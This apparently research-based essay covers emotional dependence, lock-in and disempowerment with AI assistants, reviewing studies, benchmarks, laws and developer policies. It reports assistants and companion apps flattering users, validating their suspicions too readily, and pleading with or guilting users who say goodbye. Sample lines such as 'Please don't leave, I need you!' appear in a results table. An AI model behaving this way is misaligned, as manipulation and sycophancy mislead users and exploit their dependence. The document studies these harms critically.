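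When conversations risked distorting beliefs about reality, the beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, as in the example of the inconsiderate partner. Usually Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already suspected rather than inventing something. Users tended to ask for verdicts and scripts themselves, and seldom pushed back.

Sharma and colleagues looked at four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely:

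- Vulnerability, such as being in a crisis, was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.
- Attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, was severe in about 1 in 1,200.
- Reliance and dependency, meaning that the user needs Claude to get through the day, was severe in about 1 in 2,500. Some of these users asked questions like "should I shower or eat first".
- Authority projection, meaning that the user treats Claude as a superior whose judgement outranks their own, was severe in about 1 in 3,900.

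Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe. This correlation may not be causal, since a crisis could easily lead someone both to rely on Claude and to ask it what to do.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such signs for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, for actions in about 1 in 5,600, and for value judgements in none. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may not come back to say so.

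To track changes over time, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, users have less reason to complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the sample. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Claude users in general were handing over more of their judgement.

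The study is also limited to Claude, and it treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow one person as she asks for advice week after week. It can't show what she would have believed or done without the assistant. For example, someone who asks Claude whether to leave her boyfriend might otherwise have asked a friend who had always disliked him.

Users give such conversations more thumbs-up than average, so training on ratings could encourage them. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

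The ratings changed once users seemed to have acted. Conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations better than average. A user who regrets sending a message has learned to be warier of the assistant's next draft, but one who still holds a false belief has no reason to trust the assistant less.

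## Emotional dependence on an AI assistant

Suppose the woman who asked an assistant whether to leave her boyfriend does leave him. She moves into a flat alone and keeps talking to the assistant most evenings, first about the break-up and later about her day. Plenty of people do something similar. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, have turned to it for help with their mental health.

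A user's friends might say that she is attached to the assistant, addicted to it, or just used to it. Whether using it is bad for her would depend partly on which description is right.

### Attachment, habit, addiction and dependence

A user who opens the app after dinner out of routine, without really deciding to, has a habit. She may feel nothing for the assistant, and losing it might only irritate her for a few days.

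Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than her friends do. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of an attachment bond. The person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort when upset, draws enough security from them to go out and explore, and is distressed by separation. The woman may well meet the first two. She would meet the third only if the assistant made her bolder elsewhere, perhaps by giving her the nerve to go to a party where she knows nobody.

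A behavioural addiction involves losing control. Researchers usually look for six components: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, they use it to change their mood, they need more and more of it, they feel bad without it, it causes conflict in their life, and they relapse after trying to stop. A woman who talks to an assistant until three in the morning, keeps arriving late for work, and has deleted and reinstalled the app four times shows several of these, even if she feels no affection for the assistant.

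A user can depend on an assistant emotionally, needing it for comfort or company, without being addicted to it. She might use it for only twenty minutes a day and never lose control of her use, yet be unable to calm down after a bad day without it. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of emotional dependence.

In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) proposes measuring three things separately: how strong the attachment is, how easily the person can pause or adjust their use, and what happens to their sleep, responsibilities and relationships. Someone can feel close to an AI companion, grieve when it changes, and still live a full life. Lakhan is more concerned about people who repeatedly can't step away even when something they care about requires it. Nobody has yet shown that this research framework predicts harm better than existing measures of dependence.

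### Whether users are addicted

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions in a review for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot, but feeling supported is only part of attachment and is not a sign of addiction.

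The review has limits. Dolan explains that the records of the original search did not survive, so the researchers had to reconstruct their set of studies and don't claim it is complete. The review also stops at 2025. And a lack of good evidence for addiction doesn't show that nobody is addicted, especially when researchers have often used the terms loosely.

M. Karen Shen and co-authors (2026) examined 334 Reddit posts by users who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. According to Neuroscience News, some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. So some people seem to meet several of the criteria, at least by their own account. But the researchers chose posts about addiction, so the sample can't show how common it is. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*,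 Treuer and Incze (2026) argue, mainly from early clinical observations, for treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction.

Someone who loses sleep and friends because of a chatbot is worse off whether or not psychiatrists call it an addiction. The label matters more for deciding who is responsible. A company can point out that the programming student could have closed the assistant at any time, but that defence is much weaker when a user has tried to stop and can't.

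### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied how AI assistants affect people's social lives by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers also checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

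The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group. The effects are in standard deviations, the same kind of scale as the effect sizes in the persistence trials.

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days without AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
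| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. An effect of −0.10 would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising among the significant increases, but the average increase could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen significantly over time. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's mood or general well-being.

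There are also reasons to doubt the loneliness result. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, although the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this. They had designed the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.3, three times the size of the effect they found. Participants also knew how long they were giving up AI for, and those who gave it up for two weeks, for a bonus of $80, may have reported a benefit because they expected one.

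The later result is even harder to interpret because only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI for fourteen days also said they were still using it less than the other group, though the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. Their lower loneliness may therefore partly reflect continued lower use rather than a lasting benefit of the break.

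Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of these people, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Giving up an artificial friend is therefore unlikely to explain why they felt less lonely. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that people bring assistants small requests they would otherwise make to each other. During the experiment, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. The grant writer might once have phoned a former colleague to ask what a particular funder likes and then heard about his children for ten minutes, a conversation she misses when she asks the assistant.

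This can't be the whole explanation, since only 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI. But if it is partly right, an assistant can make people lonelier without making them emotionally dependent, and researchers who look only at emotional conversations will miss the effect.

The experiment provides much less evidence about people who are emotionally dependent. It included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest. Someone who relies on an assistant for comfort every night might have become lonelier without it, at least for the first two weeks.

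### Experiments that gave people a companion

Other researchers have done the reverse and assigned people to use a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users reported more desire to connect socially after one and two weeks, whereas we would expect less if the chatbot had satisfied their need for company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, reports that in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

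That is good evidence against the idea that anyone who spends ten minutes a day with a companion will become dependent within weeks. But the trial had only 183 participants and might have missed an effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. People assigned a companion may also respond differently from people who go looking for one.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks. The assigned chatbot type and topics had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. As Lakhan points out, this can't show that heavy use caused those problems, and no group went without AI.

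*do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article published by the maker of a mobile app, reports that in some short experiments, a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Lonelier people turned to chatbots more, and using them more for company predicted more loneliness later. But PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* notes that this study was observational and relied on self-reports. Someone who is getting lonelier for other reasons might turn to a chatbot early on and then keep getting lonelier.

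The short experiments and the 12-month study could both be right, since an AI companion could cheer someone up this evening and also make them less likely to phone a friend tomorrow. Nobody has yet tested this by randomly assigning people to spend a year with or without a companion.

### When the company changes the companion

The grant writer could easily switch to another company's assistant, but an attached user wants a particular companion, and an equally capable replacement may not help. Lakhan uses this difference to separate reliance on a relationship from reliance on what AI can do. Attachment also gives the company a power over users that it doesn't have over the grant writer, because the company can take away something no competitor sells.

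The company behind Replika removed erotic role-play for all users in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority objected that minors could reach sexual content. Companions that had flirted with their users began to reply "let's change the subject". OpenAI's users had a similar but milder experience in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced a model that many of them had found warmer.

De Freitas and his colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

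People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably keener on it than most users, and the researchers measured the words they used, not their health. Any unpopular update also produces complaints. An earlier version of the research helps to separate grief from ordinary annoyance. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose their Replika, at 75 points each on a 100-point scale. But they expected to mourn their Replika more than the app or anything else on the list except a pet.

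This harm can occur even when the company does nothing wrong. Replika was responding to concerns about children, and GPT-5 reportedly flattered its users less, which is probably good for most of them. A company that kept a harmful companion running to spare its users' feelings would be doing something worse. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company does.

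The company can still choose how to make the change. Replika removed the feature without warning, then restored it in March for people who had signed up before February. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, and the reaction was weaker, though this may be because fewer people use ChatGPT for intimacy. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that companies explain what is changing and whether it is permanent, and give users a chance to say goodbye. No platform had designed such an ending when the paper appeared.

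Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this trait "vulnerability to product sunsetting". They also describe a nearly opposite trait, the absence of natural endpoints, which can make a companion hard to leave. Human friendships often fade when somebody moves away or has children, but an AI companion can remain available indefinitely, and some Replika users have felt guilty about deleting or neglecting theirs.

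For each trait, Knox and colleagues trace possible causes and possible harms. They link product sunsetting, in which a company discontinues a companion, to commercial pressure and dependence on the company's servers. As remedies, they suggest insurance to keep the servers running or a contractual duty to release the code. For relationships without an end, they suggest designing the companion to depend less on its user over time. They also analyse companions that act jealous or needy, which may discourage users from seeing other people, and companions that make users so protective that they might refuse to shut down a dangerous system. They present most of these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

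### A person with no one else

Suppose a 79-year-old retired bus driver lives alone, struggles with the stairs and is too deaf for phone calls. His wife and close friends have died. He types to an assistant for two hours every evening and would be distraught without it, so he is emotionally dependent on it.

The case that this doesn't harm him rests on comparing his evenings with and without the assistant. Suppose they add 6 units a month to his well-being with it and 3 without it. If the company withdraws the assistant, he grieves for six months, when his evenings add only 1 unit a month, and then they return to 3. He loses 12 units in total to grief. Since the assistant added 3 extra units a month, he is better off overall if he has it for more than four months before losing it. People adopt dogs they expect to outlive, and we don't usually say that a dog harmed its owners because they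 grieved when it died.

Human friends might be better for him, but that doesn't help if he can't find any. Lakhan notes that digital companionship may be especially valuable to people with limited mobility, communication or access to support, and would judge it by their own goals and the alternatives available to them.

The opposing case is that his isolation may be temporary, and the assistant could help make it permanent. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it also pushes people to look for company. Suppose a local lunch club would send a volunteer to help him down the stairs, and joining it would bring him to 8 units a month. If the assistant makes his evenings bearable enough that he never contacts the club, we should compare his 6 units with a chance of 8, not with a certain 3. He breaks even if there is a 60% chance that he would have joined without the assistant, since 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3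 = 6. If the chance is higher, he can expect to be worse off with the assistant, even before counting the risk of losing it.

The bus driver might also lose his taste for human company. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a workshop where several of the thirteen researchers stressed that a chatbot is endlessly patient and never takes offence. Cheong and colleagues worry that people who get used to this will become less tolerant of awkward silences and friction with other people. If that happened to the bus driver, he might sincerely say he no longer wanted to join a club, but that wouldn't prove he had lost nothing.

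According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* found the lowest well-being among users who confided most in AI companions, and this association was strongest among those with the fewest people in their lives. But this may be because people who feel worst have the most to confide, and those with no friends have nobody else to confide in. The deactivation experiment doesn't settle whether dependence harms isolated people either, because many of its participants had colleagues and relatives to turn to when the assistant was gone.

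The first case seems stronger for the bus driver, because a 60% chance is a lot to expect of a deaf man who can hardly manage the stairs. But if the woman in her new flat has friends across town and would probably have called one by now without the assistant, she may be losing more than she gains from her pleasant evenings with it, even though she depends on it less than he does.

Even the bus driver might have been better off with an assistant that occasionally mentioned the lunch club. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, his assistant harms him, although it has doubled the value of his evenings. They also say that failing to benefit someone isn't a harm, which is hard to reconcile with this result. It seems more accurate to say that the assistant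 has helped him less than it could have. Whether the company owed him more is a separate question, but mentioning the club would have taken very little effort, and he could have said no.

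## Designing a product so that people cannot do without it

The retired bus driver goes back to his assistant every evening because nothing else available to him is as good. Other people go back because leaving would be too hard. A company's usage figures don't distinguish between the two, but we can ask whether a user would stay if leaving were easy.

The grant writer gets 10 units a month from her assistant. Suppose a rival's new assistant would give her 10.5, a gain of 6 units over a year. She could sign up in an afternoon, but her present assistant has stored two years of notes about her charities, their budgets and the phrases each funder dislikes, and the effort of rebuilding those notes would set her back 8 units. So she stays with the worse assistant. This is lock-in, in which the difficulty of leaving keeps people using a product even when they would prefer another. If she plans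 a year ahead, the company can raise its price or let quality slip until it is about 0.67 units a month behind the rival (8 divided by 12) before she has a reason to switch.

### Memory, closing offers and return visits

The stored notes are also a large part of what makes the assistant worth 10 to her, so she has little reason to object that it keeps them, but she could object that she can't take them with her. If she could export them in a form that the rival's assistant could read, she would keep the benefit and avoid most of the difficulty of leaving. A rough test for any feature is whether it would be worth building even if it did nothing to keep users. Memory passes this test, but refusing to let people export it usually fails. European data protection law gives people a right to a portable copy of personal data they have provided, but regulators have not interpreted that right as covering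 what a company infers about them.

Memory can also make a conversation feel more intimate. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a private lawsuit by a woman who had a psychotic break in July 2025. She alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement through emotionally immersive features, including its persistent memory.

Many assistants end an answer by offering to do something else. In *‘If you like, I can….?’*, an opinion article for university teachers, Wallbank (2026) calls these offers behavioural nudges that sustain the conversation, though he grants that an offer to turn text into a table can save time. An offer helps when it names something the user wants and hadn't thought of. It is harder to defend when it only hints at something, as when the assistant in Wallbank's example offers to outline a further point because "it's actually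 really interesting". Even a useful offer can be bad for the programming student if the assistant has just explained a loop and offers to write the next one, which he was about to write for practice.

A company that judges its product by return visits can end up with features like these without anyone asking for them. Engineers might test two versions of an assistant on thousands of people like the houseplant-shop owner. One version writes stock-keeping code that works for years, and the other writes code that needs a small repair every month, so the second gets more visits. A better assistant would also bring people back more often, so the engineers can't tell from visits alone whether they have made the assistant more useful or only made people need it more.

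A company's business model affects which of these features it has reason to build. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that companies have a financial motive to maximise engagement, particularly as advertising enters AI assistants. An app that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so its most profitable customers are those who keep renewing but hardly use the product. It has less reason to prolong conversations, but strong reason to make cancelling painful. Some developers have promised not to optimise for time spent, but that promise therefore does little to prevent lock-in.

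### When a user says goodbye

Memory and closing offers can be part of the help a user came for, but it is hard to see how a plea not to leave could be. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. The researchers ran 200 conversations with each app, in which GPT-4o played the user for four pairs of messages, followed by a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's replies were manipulative. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

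The share of manipulative replies to a goodbye was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave none. Most often the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies it appealed to guilt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. In a few, it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

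De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. They may be right, but the audit can't show who was responsible for a given reply. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters. A possessive boyfriend character may plead with a user to stay because another user wrote him that way, although the company still chose to host and display him.

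In one experiment, 1,161 people each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting such a reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
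|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulative replies raised engagement "by up to 14×" seems to be based on the number of messages. The longest average stay was about six times that of the neutral group, a difference of 82 seconds. People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to write back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Many were being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

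The promise of one more thing kept people longest. They found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to quit the app, so a company that uses the tactic won't necessarily lose customers. In a further experiment, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship with the user.

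Still, staying another minute and a half is not dependence, and the researchers did not follow these people for weeks to see whether they came back more often or found it harder to stop. Such pleas are also possible only when someone says goodbye, which people did in only 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three sets the researchers examined.

### Training on what users like

A model can learn to flatter people or discourage them from leaving even if nobody at the company intends it. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of agreeable replies and to 57% of candid ones that are just as useful. No single user would notice the difference, but training would push the assistant towards agreement wherever the two conflict, until some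 other part of the training counteracted it. If a company trains on retention instead of ratings, the same process will favour whatever brings people back.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models are sycophantic, meaning that they agree or flatter excessively, and how people respond. They tested 11 models on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did, according to the paper. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human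 rate on the Reddit posts was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked 2,000 posts in which the forum judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to give one of two verdicts on these posts, so random verdicts would have produced about the same rate. We can't call this flattery without also knowing how the models judged writers whom the forum had cleared. The result for ordinary advice is better evidence, because the models could answer freely and still endorsed users far more often than human advisers did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

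Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that took their side or didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose assistant took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher.

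These differences probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the other version of the assistant was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have disliked being scolded more than they enjoyed being praised. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

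The title's claim about dependence also goes further than the data. That claim rests mainly on greater trust and on people's stated willingness to use the model again, which is a sign of future reliance but not of dependence.

The experiments are much better evidence of the incentive. People prefer an assistant that takes their side, so a company that trains on their preferences will tend to produce that kind of assistant. Other training goals, such as honesty, can limit this tendency, as they may have done in the test by Sharma and colleagues.

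### What intention adds

The grant writer is equally stuck whether or not the company meant to lock her in, but its intention helps predict what it will do next. If she finds a way to copy her notes into a rival's assistant, a company that locked her in on purpose will probably block it, while one that did so by accident has no reason to object.

Intention also affects how much we blame the company, but a company can come to intend something that began as an accident. A companion app's model might learn from retention data to say "before you go, one more thing", without anyone having written the line. Suppose a product manager then finds in a test that removing the line cuts evening use by 4%, and keeps it for that reason. The company is now using the line to keep people on the app, much as if it had written it.

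If we blamed companies only for dependence they intended, they would have a reason not to test for unintended dependence. Gabriel and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending that developers not design assistants to create emotional dependence, and that they also test for and reduce the risk of creating it unintentionally.

### Locking in someone who is no worse off

Intention matters most when the user loses nothing, as with the company that trained its assistant to write tangled code for the shop owner. She would have come back anyway, her website works, and she pays what she would have paid. If the company has wronged her, the wrong cannot be that it made her worse off.

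Designing a product this way might be exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. An exploiter can leave his victim better off. A boat owner who demands a drowning man's house in return for rescuing him saves the man's life and also exploits him. The shop owner's position is much less desperate, but the company, unlike the boat owner, created her weakness itself. It hasn't yet charged her anything for that weakness, though, and until it does, exploitation doesn't quite describe what has happened.

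Domination describes it better. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in her life at will, even if he never uses it. A servant with a kind master still has to hope that he stays kind. The tangled code has made it expensive for the shop owner to hire a freelancer. The company can raise its price or worsen its terms, and she will put up with it as long as that costs her less than hiring one. The company built this power over her deliberately, for its own profit and without telling her. On this argument, she has a complaint even before any price rise, and she would be right to be angry if she found out.

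A company could reply that every business wants loyal customers. A baker remembers what his regulars like, and an airline gives points to passengers who keep flying with it. The airline designs its points to discourage passengers from leaving, since those who switch stop building up points towards their next free flight, yet few people think this wrongs them.

The reply is right that there is nothing wrong with wanting customers to stay, but the comparison with the airline doesn't defend what the software company did. The airline announces its scheme and rewards passengers for their loyalty, and they can work out roughly what the points are worth. The software company made its product worse to keep the shop owner, and hid this from her. The comparison does defend a company that offers a discount for a year's subscription, or one whose users could take their data elsewhere but stay because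 its memory feature is good.

The reply is also partly right about scale. If a freelancer would untangle the code for $200, the company has about $200 worth of power over the shop owner, and "domination" is too strong a word for that. The word fits the bus driver's case better, because no freelancer can rebuild his companion at any price.

### Measuring it across models

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) offers a way to compare how often models behave in ways that may foster attachment or dependence. It uses a design code, written with help from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, that has three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with one another, and not prolong use for its own sake. Under the third, the code bans "engagement hooks", which are tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster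 emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. An informed adult can override the defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

The benchmark has 969 opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 322 are original and 647 are rewritten versions. For each message, the researchers listed the requirements that a reply might break, 3,147 checks in all. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies of 26 models, and the ranking hardly changed when models from OpenAI and Google did the judging.

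| Model | Released | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 67.3% |

The open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%. More capable models didn't necessarily do better, and giving a model more time to think made no difference. On 229 longer conversations, which the researchers have kept private so that developers can't train on them, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra again had the lowest rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%.

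These percentages don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. A check entered the benchmark only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so the messages are unusually likely to prompt bad replies. The overall score is also only a rough measure of dependence, because just one of the nine requirements tested is about engagement hooks. Others cover things like a chatbot saying "we" as if it were human.

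One of the requirements that models break most often is that they must not present themselves as able to comfort someone in distress or as a replacement for human company. The second part seems sensible, but the first would count against the bus driver's assistant for much of what makes his evenings better. Huang and colleagues say that a violation indicates behaviour linked to risk, not demonstrated harm.

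The fall from Grok-3 to Grok-4.7 took 19 months, so companies can evidently change this behaviour fairly quickly. That weakens the excuse that it is an unavoidable side effect of training. But a benchmark that only measures harmful behaviour can't show whether an assistant helps users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tries to cover both. Simulated users hold long conversations with a model, and a judge looks for desirable as well as harmful behaviour.

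### Laws and lawsuits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove what the company intended. But the ban doesn't name dependence, so someone would have to show that the dependence was likely to cause significant harm. The ban could plausibly protect the bus driver, who is old and deaf, but it may not cover the woman in her new flat, because loneliness isn't clearly one of the listed vulnerabilities.

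California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law lets injured users sue, but it doesn't name dependence as a harm. An earlier version of the bill would have barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The disclosure rule may do little to counter flattery, since in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written them.

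China's regulator addressed dependence most directly. Its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services would forbid providers to make addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They would also require emotional companion services to be easy to exit, and forbid providers to obstruct users who want to leave. These exit rules would cover most of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues collected. But the ban on design goals depends on the provider's intention, so it would be hard to apply if a model learned to encourage dependence in training without the provider intending it.

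In the United States, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share the same counsel and large identical passages, and that many of the claims echo those Meta settled in August over its social media products. According to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responded that it already provides parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

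News reports differ on how prominent dependence is in the eight complaints. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health* (2026) lists "dangerous emotional dependencies" among the allegations, while Xinhua's account mentions trust and time spent. Florida's earlier suit, filed on 1 June 2026, centres on dependence. According to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the 83-page complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to foster emotional dependence in order to increase engagement and subscription revenue. These are all allegations, not court findings.

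The legal basis of the eight suits also limits what they could establish about dependence. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the states accuse OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices for marketing its products as safe. Deception concerns what a company tells people, so a company could avoid that claim by admitting that its product is hard to give up. Even then, a state could still challenge the design itself as unfair.

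## Developers' rules on reliance and the test of reflective endorsement

Few laws deal with dependence, but developers write their own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave, and they train the models to match it. To address users' reliance on a model, Anthropic mostly asks whether the user would approve of that reliance, while OpenAI began by listing things its models must not do.

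### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith and published by Anthropic in January 2026, asks Claude not to foster excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it, which describes the houseplant-shop owner almost exactly. The programming student falls under an exception, which asks Claude to act differently if a person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

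Reliance passes the test of reflective endorsement if the person would approve of it after informed and unpressured thought. Being pleased with an answer isn't enough to show this approval, since Claude users tended to give a thumbs-up even to potentially disempowering conversations.

The passage contains two standards, a person's genuine interest and what they would endorse. If Feinberg is right that lacking a skill harms only people with a stake in it, the two will rarely conflict. But someone who thinks understanding how things work is good for everybody will say the shop owner can sincerely endorse reliance that isn't in her interest. Askell and Carlsmith don't settle this, though their code example suggests they would accept her judgment.

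Claude's developers want it to avoid fostering "problematic forms of complacency and dependence". When people rely on AI for their beliefs, the developers also think their trust should depend on whether the AI is reliable, and a user's approval can't satisfy that condition. The charity volunteer who passes on wrong answers about parking might happily endorse his reliance on the assistant, but his trust would still fail the condition.

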